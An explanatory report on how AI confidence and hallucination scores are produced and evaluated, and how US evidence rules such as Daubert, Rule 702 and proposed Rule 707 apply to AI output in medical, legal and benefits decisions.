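# Reliability standards for AI confidence scores in medical, legal and administrative decisions

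## AI confidence scores and the courts' tests for scientific evidence

A confidence score is a number presented as a measure of how likely an AI output is to be correct. Many now accompany text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which build an answer one word or word-piece (a "token") at a time. These models sometimes hallucinate, which means they state as fact something that is false or that their source does not support. Some detectors therefore give a hallucination score, on which a high number indicates that the output is probably invented.

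A doctor treating lung cancer might ask a hospital's AI system which mutation the drug sotorasib targets and see the answer "KRAS G12C" with "92% confident" beside it. The number is meant to help the doctor decide whether to accept the answer or check it against the drug's label. A benefits officer faces a similar choice when a system marks a claimant "not eligible, 92%" and forty more files are waiting. The number saves time if it is reliable, but an unreliable one may discourage a check that would have caught a mistake.

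Neither screen shows what the 92% refers to. It may be the share of similar answers that turned out right in a test, the average of the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or the number the model wrote when a developer asked how sure it was. Only the first would show the doctor how often such answers are right.

### Where the number comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the model's own word probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program can read and combine these. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues explain in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Long answers therefore tend to score low, even when each token is highly probable. For example, twenty tokens at 0.95 each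 give about 0.36. The usual correction averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of adding them, which brings the same answer back to 0.95. Farquhar and colleagues used this correction with some success, but they found little theoretical justification for it in the literature. A vendor could therefore report either 36% or 95% for the same answer from the same model.

Word probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. A model that is certain Paris is the capital of France may still split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so each wording gets a lower probability than the answer they share.

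A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, prompted eleven models to answer test questions and to give the probability of being right as a number from 0 to 1. The model generates a number such as "0.92" as text, in the same way as the rest of its answer, and there may be no calculation behind it. On one test, about life expectancy, the chat models gave rounded figures 91% of the time, which looks more like the way people talk about confidence than like a measurement. Some systems use words such as "likely" instead, and somebody must then decide what frequency each word stands for.

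Agreement among repeated answers is another kind of evidence. Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so a model with no firm basis for an answer will often give different answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "confabulations" for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a detection framework from 2026, estimates how common each word of an answer is across the repeated samples and treats unusual words as a warning. Semantic entropy, worked through below, compares the answers' meanings instead of their words.

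Detectors trained on internal activity need access to the inside of the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers collect hidden states for answers already known to be right or wrong, and fit a statistical classifier that turns a new hidden state into a probability of hallucination. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes several designs. SAPLMA, from 2023, reads the last layer at the final token of the answer. The paper's own detector, DRIFT, reads four layers in the upper part of the network and measures how the numbers change from one to another. Both detectors need labelled examples, and a hospital that reaches its model only through a vendor's interface may be unable to build either detector.

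The remaining option is to have a second model act as judge, reading the question and rating the answer. In part of the study by Michael and colleagues, the models rated ready-made answers, half of them deliberately false, instead of writing their own. In a closely related method, P(True), a model rates its own main answer. It is given that answer along with a list of answers it has generated, and the score is the probability it assigns to the option "True". A judge also makes errors, so its ratings need testing as much as the answers do.

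### Semantic entropy by hand

Farquhar and colleagues published the semantic entropy method in *Nature* in 2024, and researchers still compare newer detectors with it. The calculation is short enough to do on paper. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the method as ready for use as a safety gate in clinical workflows.

The system first asks the model the same question ten times. Another language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in one group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" land together. What remains is to measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. For each group, multiply its share of the answers by the natural logarithm of that share; then add up the results and drop the minus sign. (The full method weights each answer by its token probabilities. The version here only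 counts answers. It performs about as well and works on models whose internals are closed.)

Say that seven of the ten answers about sotorasib mean KRAS G12C, which is correct, two mean KRAS G12D, and one names some other gene. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80

Ten answers with the same meaning form one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum entropy, about 2.30.

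Entropy is not a probability of being right, and there is no obvious way to convert it into one. A five-five split gives 0.69, lower than the 0.80 above, even though each answer has only half the votes and the leading answer above had seven tenths. If a product turns entropy into "92% confident", somebody chose a conversion, and that conversion needs its own test.

A larger problem arises when the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose it learned the wrong mutation from faulty training data and answers "KRAS G12D" ten times out of ten. The entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues built the method to catch arbitrary errors and acknowledge that it does not help with consistent ones. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the work, Sebastian Farquhar said the most dangerous failures occur when a system "does something bad but is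 confident and systematic". This problem is especially serious for a benefits agency, because a model that misreads one eligibility rule may misread it in every file to which the rule applies, and those files would then receive the highest agreement scores.

The grouping step can also fail by treating equivalent answers as different. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Whether a full date and a year count as the same answer depends on the use. They probably do in a trivia quiz, but not for a limitation deadline.

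Longer documents take more work because one paragraph can contain a dozen claims. For short biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method identified false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true. The test was small, and biographies are quite different from discharge letters or legal briefs.

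### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system gives 100 answers a confidence score of 0.9 and 90 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. The results showed the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists also find in people. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and when they rated other models' answers, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The worst case was the life-expectancy test when a guess had to fall within one year of a person's age at death. Stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the real chance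 of being right was 9.6%.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the figures may well be better for current ones. Even within the study, the models marketed as reasoning models were nearly calibrated on the life-expectancy test overall (53.5% confidence against 54.2% accuracy), while the chat models were not (66.5% against 52.8%). The exact gap matters less than the pattern that a system's confidence scores can understate its accuracy on routine files and overstate it on difficult ones, where an official presumably most wants help.

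Discrimination is a score's ability to rank right outputs above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. A score that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 discriminates perfectly, but anyone who reads 0.98 as a 98% chance of being right will accept the wrong answers too. Conversely, a system that is right 80% of the time and scores every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no use for deciding which answers to check.

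The common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three correct outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong outputs score 0.7 and 0.5, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong output. The correct output scores higher in five of them (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

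Farquhar and colleagues compared methods on this measure over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed from word probabilities without grouping, and 0.687 for a detector trained on hidden states. Even at an AUROC of 0.790, the wrong answer looks more trustworthy in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The trained detector also lost accuracy when the questions differed from those in its training data. This difference, called distribution shift, is hard to avoid when a product moves from a laboratory to a clinic.

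Later results are less encouraging. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested twenty-two detection methods on six datasets and found that in four of them the prompt contained the correct answer. On one of those four, a program that only compared wording, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. High scores on such datasets are therefore weak evidence that a detector works. In the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, the models answered freely. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, SAPLMA and DRIFT reached about 0.91, while the methods that train without labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from documents supplied to it, every method, including semantic entropy, scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than guessing.

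Both findings call for caution. An automated judge decided which HaluBench answers were right, so the 0.91 partly measures agreement with another AI model. Human experts labelled RAGTruth, but that comparison used only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and other models might give a different result. Even so, a tool that answers from a benefits manual or a case file does a task much closer to RAGTruth's than to a quiz, so an agency buying one has good reason to ask which test set produced the advertised AUROC.

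### How US courts test scientific evidence

American judges have worked on a related problem for about a century. Expert witnesses may offer opinions that ordinary witnesses may not, and neither the judge nor the jury can usually check the science. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence. The key passage, quoted in LSU Law's *The Frye Rule*, describes a "twilight zone" between experiment and demonstration, and requires that a technique have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Under that test a judge could more or less count the scientists who accepted a technique, as the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) observes in its guide for federal judges.

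The Supreme Court gave federal judges a harder job in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for birth defects, and the trial court had excluded their expert evidence because the field did not generally accept its methods as proof of causation. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could not be the only test. The judge must act as a "gatekeeper" and decide whether the method is reliable. To help with that decision the Court listed what are now known as the Daubert factors:

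- whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards and controls govern its use
- how far the scientific community generally accepts it

A judge may give a Daubert factor little weight or consider others, and may admit evidence based on a sound method that has not been published. Daubert sets no maximum error rate. The judge weighs the rate along with the other factors, and no rate by itself guarantees admission or exclusion. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in a partial dissent that the ruling would turn judges into "amateur scientists". The same worry applies to a hospital manager or agency head who has to evaluate an AUROC.

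The plaintiffs lost again when the Bendectin case went back to the appeals court. Their experts had done the key research for the lawsuit, nobody had reviewed it, and they had not explained their method. The court said it had received "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". A vendor that supports a confidence score with only a list of its scientists and a headline accuracy figure provides about the same kind of evidence.

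Two later cases moved attention from the method to its use. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), a man blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice exposed to PCBs developed a different kind of cancer, and partly on four studies of human populations that also did not support the experts' conclusion. The Supreme Court found too great an "analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. It wrote, in the ruling published on FindLaw, that a court need not admit an opinion tied to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so. Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the decision and argued that the experts could properly draw on all the studies together, even if no single one proved the point.

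The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including that of engineers. The case arose from a tire blowout in which a passenger died. The plaintiffs' expert, Dennis Carlson, looked for four physical signs of misuse and, if he found fewer than two, concluded that the tire was defective. This tire was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed some of the signs on Carlson's list. The Court asked whether Carlson could reliably determine why this particular tire failed, rather than whether inspecting tires by eye and hand works in general, and it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. Similarly, an AI confidence score may perform well on average across thousands of test questions but be unreliable for one unusual patient.

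Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now includes these principles. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment in 2000 added the requirements about data, methods and application. The 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" because many courts had been leaving doubts about an expert's data and application to the jury. It also tightened the wording on application so that an expert may not claim more than the method supports.

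This last change grew out of concern about forensic science. According to Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Eric Lander, who co-chaired a White House advisory project on forensic testimony, asked the rules committee for a note setting standards against invalid or overstated evidence. The committee could issue a note only with a change to the rule. In the note to the 2023 amendment, the committee tells forensic experts to avoid claiming 100% certainty when their method is subjective, and advises judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. The same advice might apply to displaying "99.9% confident" beside an AI output.

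"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. It does not mean that an AI answer with a score of 51% is good enough. According to the committee's notes, reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so a judge can admit an opinion that later turns out to be wrong. The rule governs expert testimony in federal courts and does not bind a doctor or a benefits office. A draft rule, proposed Rule 707, would apply the same requirements to AI output that a party offers in court without an expert.

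### Turning the factors into questions about a score

The factors are a workable list of questions even outside the courtroom. The table adds two requirements from Rule 702, one on data and one on application. In the row on error, a threshold is the score at which an output gets different treatment, such as acceptance without further review.

| What a court considers | What to ask about a confidence score |
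|---|---|
| Testing | What does "92%" predict, and what result would prove it wrong? |
| Peer review and publication | Has anyone outside the company examined the method and the results? |
| Known or potential error rate | How many outputs marked 92% are wrong, and how many wrong outputs pass the threshold? |
| Standards and controls | Who fixes the model version, the prompts and the threshold, and who notices if they change? |
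| General acceptance | Do specialists in this field rely on this kind of score, and on what evidence? |
| Sufficient data (Rule 702) | How many cases did the test include, and who decided which answers were right? |
| Reliable application (Rule 702, Joiner, Kumho Tire) | Did the test cases resemble this patient, claimant or legal question? |

Semantic entropy would do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Its claim is testable, and *Nature* published the work after peer review. Its average AUROC of 0.790 measures how well it ranks answers, but a hospital would still need to know how many wrong answers get past its own threshold. On controls, the published results come from ten samples per question and a particular model to group them, so a vendor that cuts the samples to three to save money needs new figures.

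Application is the weakest point. Farquhar and colleagues included life-science questions, but they withheld the source passages to make the questions harder, and most of their tests used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A current hospital system that looks up its answers in clinical guidelines differs from the systems they tested, and the RAGTruth results suggest that the difference could be large. A judge would probably see the kind of analytical gap that led to the exclusion of the experts' testimony in Joiner. The hospital could close the gap by testing the score on its own questions, with its own system, against answers that its pharmacists have checked.

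## What US courts now ask of AI output

In a federal trial, whether anyone has to close a gap like the hospital's may depend on who presents the AI output. If an expert witness relies on it, Rule 702 requires the judge to examine the data, the method and its application to the case before the jury hears the opinion. But a party may offer the output through an ordinary ("lay") witness, such as the employee who typed the question and printed the answer. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that witness, and the printout may only have to meet the much lower standard for authentication.

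### How a printout can avoid Rule 702

Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the result of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The judge need only decide that a reasonable jury could find the result accurate. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a computer record in writing, so that no witness has to appear to authenticate it.

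Suppose the government prosecutes a benefits claimant for fraud, and the agency's software has marked the claim "false, 92%". An investigator testifies to entering the file number, printing the screen and having found the software right before. A judge might accept this testimony as sufficient under Rule 901(b)(9), even though the investigator cannot say what the 92% measures or how many claims marked this way are honest. If the government called a statistician to give the same opinion, the judge would have to decide whether the statistician's method was more likely than not reliable, and would probably exclude the opinion because those questions about the 92% were unanswered.

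Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, has called for eliminating Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, considers that call alongside a study of court opinions on the rule. The judges and lawyers who draft federal evidence rules have so far preferred to keep the rule and work on an additional one for AI.

### Copilot, patent scores and an AirTag

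*Matter of Weber* (2024) shows how much a judge can learn when there is a witness to question. In this trust dispute in a New York surrogate's court, a damages expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check some calculations but could not remember the prompts or say what sources Copilot had used. New York still applies the Frye test, which requires general acceptance in the field. The expert said that such tools are generally accepted but could not name a publication that confirmed it.

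The judge then tried Copilot on three court computers, asking each time what a $250,000 investment in a particular fund would have grown to. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge took this variation as a reason to doubt the tool, although the answers differed by only about 0.3%, which might not matter much to an award of damages. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can first hold a hearing on its admissibility.

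*Jackson v. NuVasive* involved software-generated patent scores, which more closely resemble confidence scores. The problem was that they came without an explanation of how the software had reached them. If one patent scores 87 and another 61, for example, an opposing expert cannot check either figure without knowing what went into it, and the apparent precision may make the comparison look better founded than it is.

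In *United States v. Gafford*, the court admitted evidence from an AirTag, Apple's small tracker for keys and luggage, on the testimony of a person who used it. This seems reasonable for a consumer product, because owners regularly find out whether the map is right when they look for their keys. The benefits investigator gets much less feedback, because the agency may never discover that a rejected claim was honest. The investigator might use the software for years without learning how often it is wrong.

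### Proposed Rule 707, from the first draft to the second

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, began studying AI in 2023. Its proposed Rule 707 is not in force. As National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains, the version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if a witness giving the same evidence would have had to meet them. That version exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

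Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee received 59 written comments on the proposed rule by the February 2026 deadline. Only 3 supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it could include faxes and emails, and some found the exemption for simple instruments vague. Commenters also worried that the rule would create a way to get AI evidence admitted without an expert.

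The committee's Reporter, Professor Daniel Capra, responded with three drafts. The least strict ordinarily required an expert to establish reliability before the judge could admit the output, but allowed other proof. The second always required an expert at that stage. The strictest also required an expert at trial, which would have made the new rule almost the same as Rule 702. At their meeting on 7 May 2026, committee members preferred the middle draft.

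| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | A product of artificial intelligence, as a 2020 statute defines it |
| Reliability standard | A reference to Rule 702(a)–(d) | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | No express requirement | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule's text | Required |
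| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts open to judicial notice |

Under the redraft, the expert has to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but might never appear before the jury. Professor Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised on the rule, noted that the redraft requires a party to "provide" an expert, and took this to mean that a written statement could be enough for the judge. In that case, the jury would see the output without hearing from a witness whom the other side could cross-examine.

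The Committee Note, the official commentary that accompanies a rule, acknowledges this difficulty. It suggests that the judge warn jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The opponent could also attack the output with reports, data, its own expert or examples of inconsistent results. Running a prompt several times, as the judge did in Weber, would be an easy way to look for inconsistencies.

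A party would have to give reasonable notice that it plans to use the evidence, so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond. The redraft does not specify a number of days. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a party may not know before trial that it will need an expert.

The definition of AI comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers machine-based systems that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This includes a great deal of ordinary software. But the rule applies only where Rule 702 would govern the same statement from a human witness, and it excludes facts open to judicial notice, which are so well established that a judge can accept them without proof. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps.

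The redraft would probably cover confidence scores. If a human witness told a jury that an identification was 92% likely to be correct, the other side could demand to know where the figure came from, and Rule 702 would apply to the answer. Under the redraft, a party that offered a printout with the same figure would have to account for it in the same way.

### Five things for the judge to consider

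The redraft's Committee Note lists five considerations that a judge would usually weigh. They are more specific than the Daubert factors and could almost serve as a checklist for anyone buying or testing an AI system.

The judge should consider whether the inputs are good enough to produce a valid result. For example, the training data should represent the population in the case well enough for the system to be accurate. Fraud software trained mostly on salaried workers may treat a self-employed claimant's irregular income as a sign of dishonesty. The agency would need to know who was in the training data, but a vendor may be reluctant to disclose this.

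**Validation in similar circumstances.** The court considers whether anyone has tested the system under conditions sufficiently similar to those of the case. Good results on typed application forms do not show that a score is reliable for scanned handwriting, even if the same software processes both. The Note does not define "sufficiently similar", so the parties would have to argue about which differences matter.

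**Records and reproducibility.** The Note also directs attention to what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The expert in Weber would have done badly on this point. Language model output is harder to reproduce and audit because the same prompt can give different answers and a vendor may replace the model between the decision and the trial. To defend a score two years later, an agency would need to have saved the prompt, input documents, model version, settings and original answer, since rerunning the prompt on the current model would show only what that model does.

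A judge should ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and outside evaluators have access to it. The Note mentions research licences as one way to give access, provided they are "meaningfully available". A licence that only the vendor's chosen partners could get would presumably not meet that condition.

**Information for the opponent.** The other side should receive enough information about how and why the process works, including the kind it would get about a human expert's conclusions. This may be difficult when one company's product runs on another company's model. One witness noted in written testimony for a January 2026 hearing that many programs use ChatGPT in the background, and asked whether OpenAI would have to turn over its training materials or source code (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The redraft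 leaves that question to the judge and to the separate rules on pretrial disclosure.

### When nobody can explain the process

Nobody can fully explain why a large language model gave a particular answer. Developers can describe how they trained it, but training adjusts billions of internal numbers, and nobody chose what each one does. The Note loosely describes this as a machine that has learned to program itself. The Note advises that when a process has no explanation, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable.

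This alone would exclude most modern AI, but the Note says a party may overcome the problem by having an expert show how the system was trained and establish, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The Note compares this with experts who testify from experience. They may be unable to describe every step in their thinking, but they still have to explain why their experience is a sound basis for the opinion.

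The agency could test the fraud software on 1,000 old claims that investigators have since resolved by other means. If the software marks 200 of them "false" with a score of at least 90%, and 6 of those 200 are honest, the error rate among the marked claims is 6/200, or 3%. A statistician could present the test and describe the software's training, and a judge might admit the output even though nobody knows why the software marked any particular claim.

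The same test could show a much higher error rate for people in one defendant's situation. Suppose 20 of the marked claims came from self-employed people and 4 of the 6 mistakes were among them. The error rate for that group is 4/20, or 20%. Twenty claims are too few for a precise estimate, but a self-employed claimant's lawyer would have good reason to argue that the 3% figure does not apply. An explanation of how the software works might have revealed the problem with irregular income directly, while validation alone would reveal it only if somebody thought to check self-employed claimants separately.

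The Note sets no maximum for a "low" rate of error. Under the Note, the reliability standards "will ordinarily be impossible to meet without presenting an expert", but convincing validation tests and objective studies could be enough in rare cases. Some commenters had argued that AI might one day validate itself, which would make an absolute requirement for an expert outdated. This exception allows for that possibility, but a vendor's own report of its AI's accuracy would be a weak basis for the exception, given the Note's emphasis on independent evaluation.

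Output that satisfied Rule 702 or Rule 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9). But AI output that amounts to expert opinion would no longer be admissible just because it satisfied Rule 901(b)(9), so the investigator's testimony alone would not be enough to admit the printout.

### Arguments for and against the rule

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association were among the many commenters who thought it was time for a rule. They said parties were already presenting AI output without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the May meeting that defenders were seeing this too. Owens gave the example of Cellebrite, which extracts data from phones. A simple copy of a phone's contents might need no expert, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships from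 it is doing an expert's analysis. Roth added that current law would let a judge admit such an analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702, and called that untenable.

The Department of Justice has opposed the rule at each stage. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that it cast the only vote against publishing the first draft. The department mainly argues that the existing rules are enough. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes its view that the rule "would serve little purpose". At the May meeting, the department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She also said that the problem had not yet appeared in court. Shapiro worried about the rule's effect on the many common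 technologies that combine AI with other methods, and considered judicial notice too subjective to protect the accepted ones.

A judge can already ask for an expert, as the department says, but whether that happens depends on the judge and usually on a lawyer who knows enough to object. Civil and criminal litigators have also warned, according to Law360, that judges are accepting AI evidence at face value. Published decisions do little to settle the disagreement over how often this happens, because a judge who admits a printout without objection has little reason to write an opinion about it.

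Other opponents feared that the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that favours free markets, supported the aim of the first draft but argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Parties might read a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert as an invitation to dispense with the expert. The presumption in the redraft partly meets this objection, and the committee states in the accompanying Note that it does not want to encourage parties to choose AI over live witnesses.

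Some commenters wanted standards for AI that were independent of Rule 702. Capra advised against this because the same output would then face one test when an expert used it and another when no expert did. A confidence score of 92%, for example, could be held to different standards depending on whether an expert presented it to the jury.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, has proposed treating AI statements as hearsay instead. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it, and an AI system cannot be cross-examined either. Under Bellin's approach, a chatbot's answer would be inadmissible by default, and a judge could exclude it without understanding its error rate.

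The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit AI output. According to Furman, the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is a fair point, but the lack of cross-examination is also a reason a jury might need protection from the output. The greater practical problem is that a hearsay rule would exclude accurate output along with inaccurate output unless an exception applied. Experts could probably still use some excluded output, because Rule 703 lets them rely on inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably rely on that kind of material. The dispute would then be about whether the method is reliable under Rule 702.

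### The October 2026 meeting and what followed

The May redraft changed so much that the committee agreed it would need a new round of public comment. Members decided unanimously to wait and discuss it in the autumn with AI specialists and practising lawyers. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists the meeting for 15 October in Boston. Members planned to consider the redraft together with draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images that look genuine). According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the purpose was to ask whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to write them.

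News coverage focused on deepfakes. The day after the meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta and a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges had encountered a deepfake challenge. The survey does not show how often judges see openly acknowledged AI output, which Rule 707 addresses.

The whole project appears to be losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" it because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. The text might still be kept for later use, as the committee had already considered finishing a deepfake rule and holding it back until courts needed it.

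Rule 707 could not have taken effect soon even if the discussion in Boston had been favourable. It would still need another comment period, then approval from the committee, the Standing Committee above it, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, after which Congress could intervene. Rule 707 is not among the evidence rules open for comment until 15 February 2027, which are Rules 104 and 902, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*. In May, the committee expected that a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before 1 December 2028. Publication a year later would move the earliest date to December 2029, which fits the estimate of more than three years in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Until then, a lawyer who wants a federal judge to examine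 an AI score offered without an expert will have to object under the existing rules.

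## Stating what a score claims and testing the claim

A lawyer objecting to a confidence score can start by asking what the score predicts. Testability is the first Daubert factor, and nobody can test "92%" until someone writes down what would make it true. A usable statement specifies the type of error, the unit of text, the cases it covers, the version of the system and the threshold. If any of these is missing, the same number can be true on one reading and false on another.

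### What "0.9" can mean

Suppose a benefits office uses a system that reads a claimant's file, drafts a decision letter and displays 0.9 beside it. The number might concern whether the letter cites invented sources, such as a nonexistent regulation, whether the file supports its statements, or whether those statements are true. People easily confuse the last two. If an employer's form gives the wrong monthly income and the letter repeats it, the file supports the statement even though it is false. The letter might also correctly name the claimant's county when the file never mentions it, which makes the statement true but unsupported. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of how researchers test hallucination detectors, point out that test sets differ in whether they count invented sources, unsupported statements or false statements as errors. A detector's high score on one test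 set may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another.

The choice of unit matters at least as much. If an office writes 100 letters of ten sentences each, and 100 of the 1,000 sentences are wrong, it can truthfully say that 90% of the sentences are right. But the number of error-free letters depends on how the errors are distributed. It is zero if every letter contains one wrong sentence, 90 if all the wrong sentences are in ten letters, and about 35 if the errors are scattered at random (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). According to *HalluLens* (2025), the test set HaluEval 2.0 reports both the share of false statements in each response and the share of responses with at least one false statement.

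Even finer differences can change a result. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which a detector marks part of a text as wrong. The same marking scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels are applied by character, word, name or sentence. A decision is another unit, since a letter may contain a wrong date and still give the right result, or have every fact right and the wrong result, such as the refusal of a valid claim.

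An accuracy figure for a threshold of 0.9 could describe all letters that score at least 0.9 or only those that score 0.90. If 100 letters score 0.90 and 80 of them are right, while 300 letters score 0.99 and 291 of them are right, then 371 of the 400 letters are right, or about 93%. A vendor can therefore advertise that letters passing the 0.9 threshold are right more than 90% of the time, even though letters that score 0.90 are right only 80% of the time.

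The office also needs to know which claims and which version the figure comes from. A testable statement might be: "When version 4.2 writes letters about new housing claims, the claimant's file supports at least 90% of the sentences it scores at 0.9 or above." An office could check whether this is true, though someone could reasonably want a stricter figure or a measure of a different type of error.

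### What the letter leaves out

Suppose the claimant qualifies for a hardship exemption and the letter doesn't mention it. Every sentence in the letter could still be true and supported, and a score of 0.99 for those sentences could be accurate. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, distinguishes errors of commission, which appear in the text, from errors of omission, where the text leaves something out. Its legal example comes from a New York judge, who considers AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division a major problem.

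Williams argues that nobody can find an omission by reviewing the output, even in principle, and that the only way to find one is to redo the work. This seems slightly too strong, because an experienced officer might notice that a standard exemption is missing. But the officer would notice it from knowing the rules, and a score for the sentences in the letter would not help. An office that worries about omissions needs a separate test, in which one officer reads the file and lists what the letter must contain, and a colleague then compares the letter with the list.

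### Planning a test that the score could fail

The office should decide before the test what result would refute the claim. For the housing letters, it could take one qualifying sentence from each of 400 letters and agree that fewer than 350 supported sentences would count as failure. A system that just met the 90% claim would fail about 4% of the time, and one whose real figure was 85% would fail about 90% of the time. Taking several sentences from one letter would make the test look larger than it is, because mistakes in the same letter often have the same cause.

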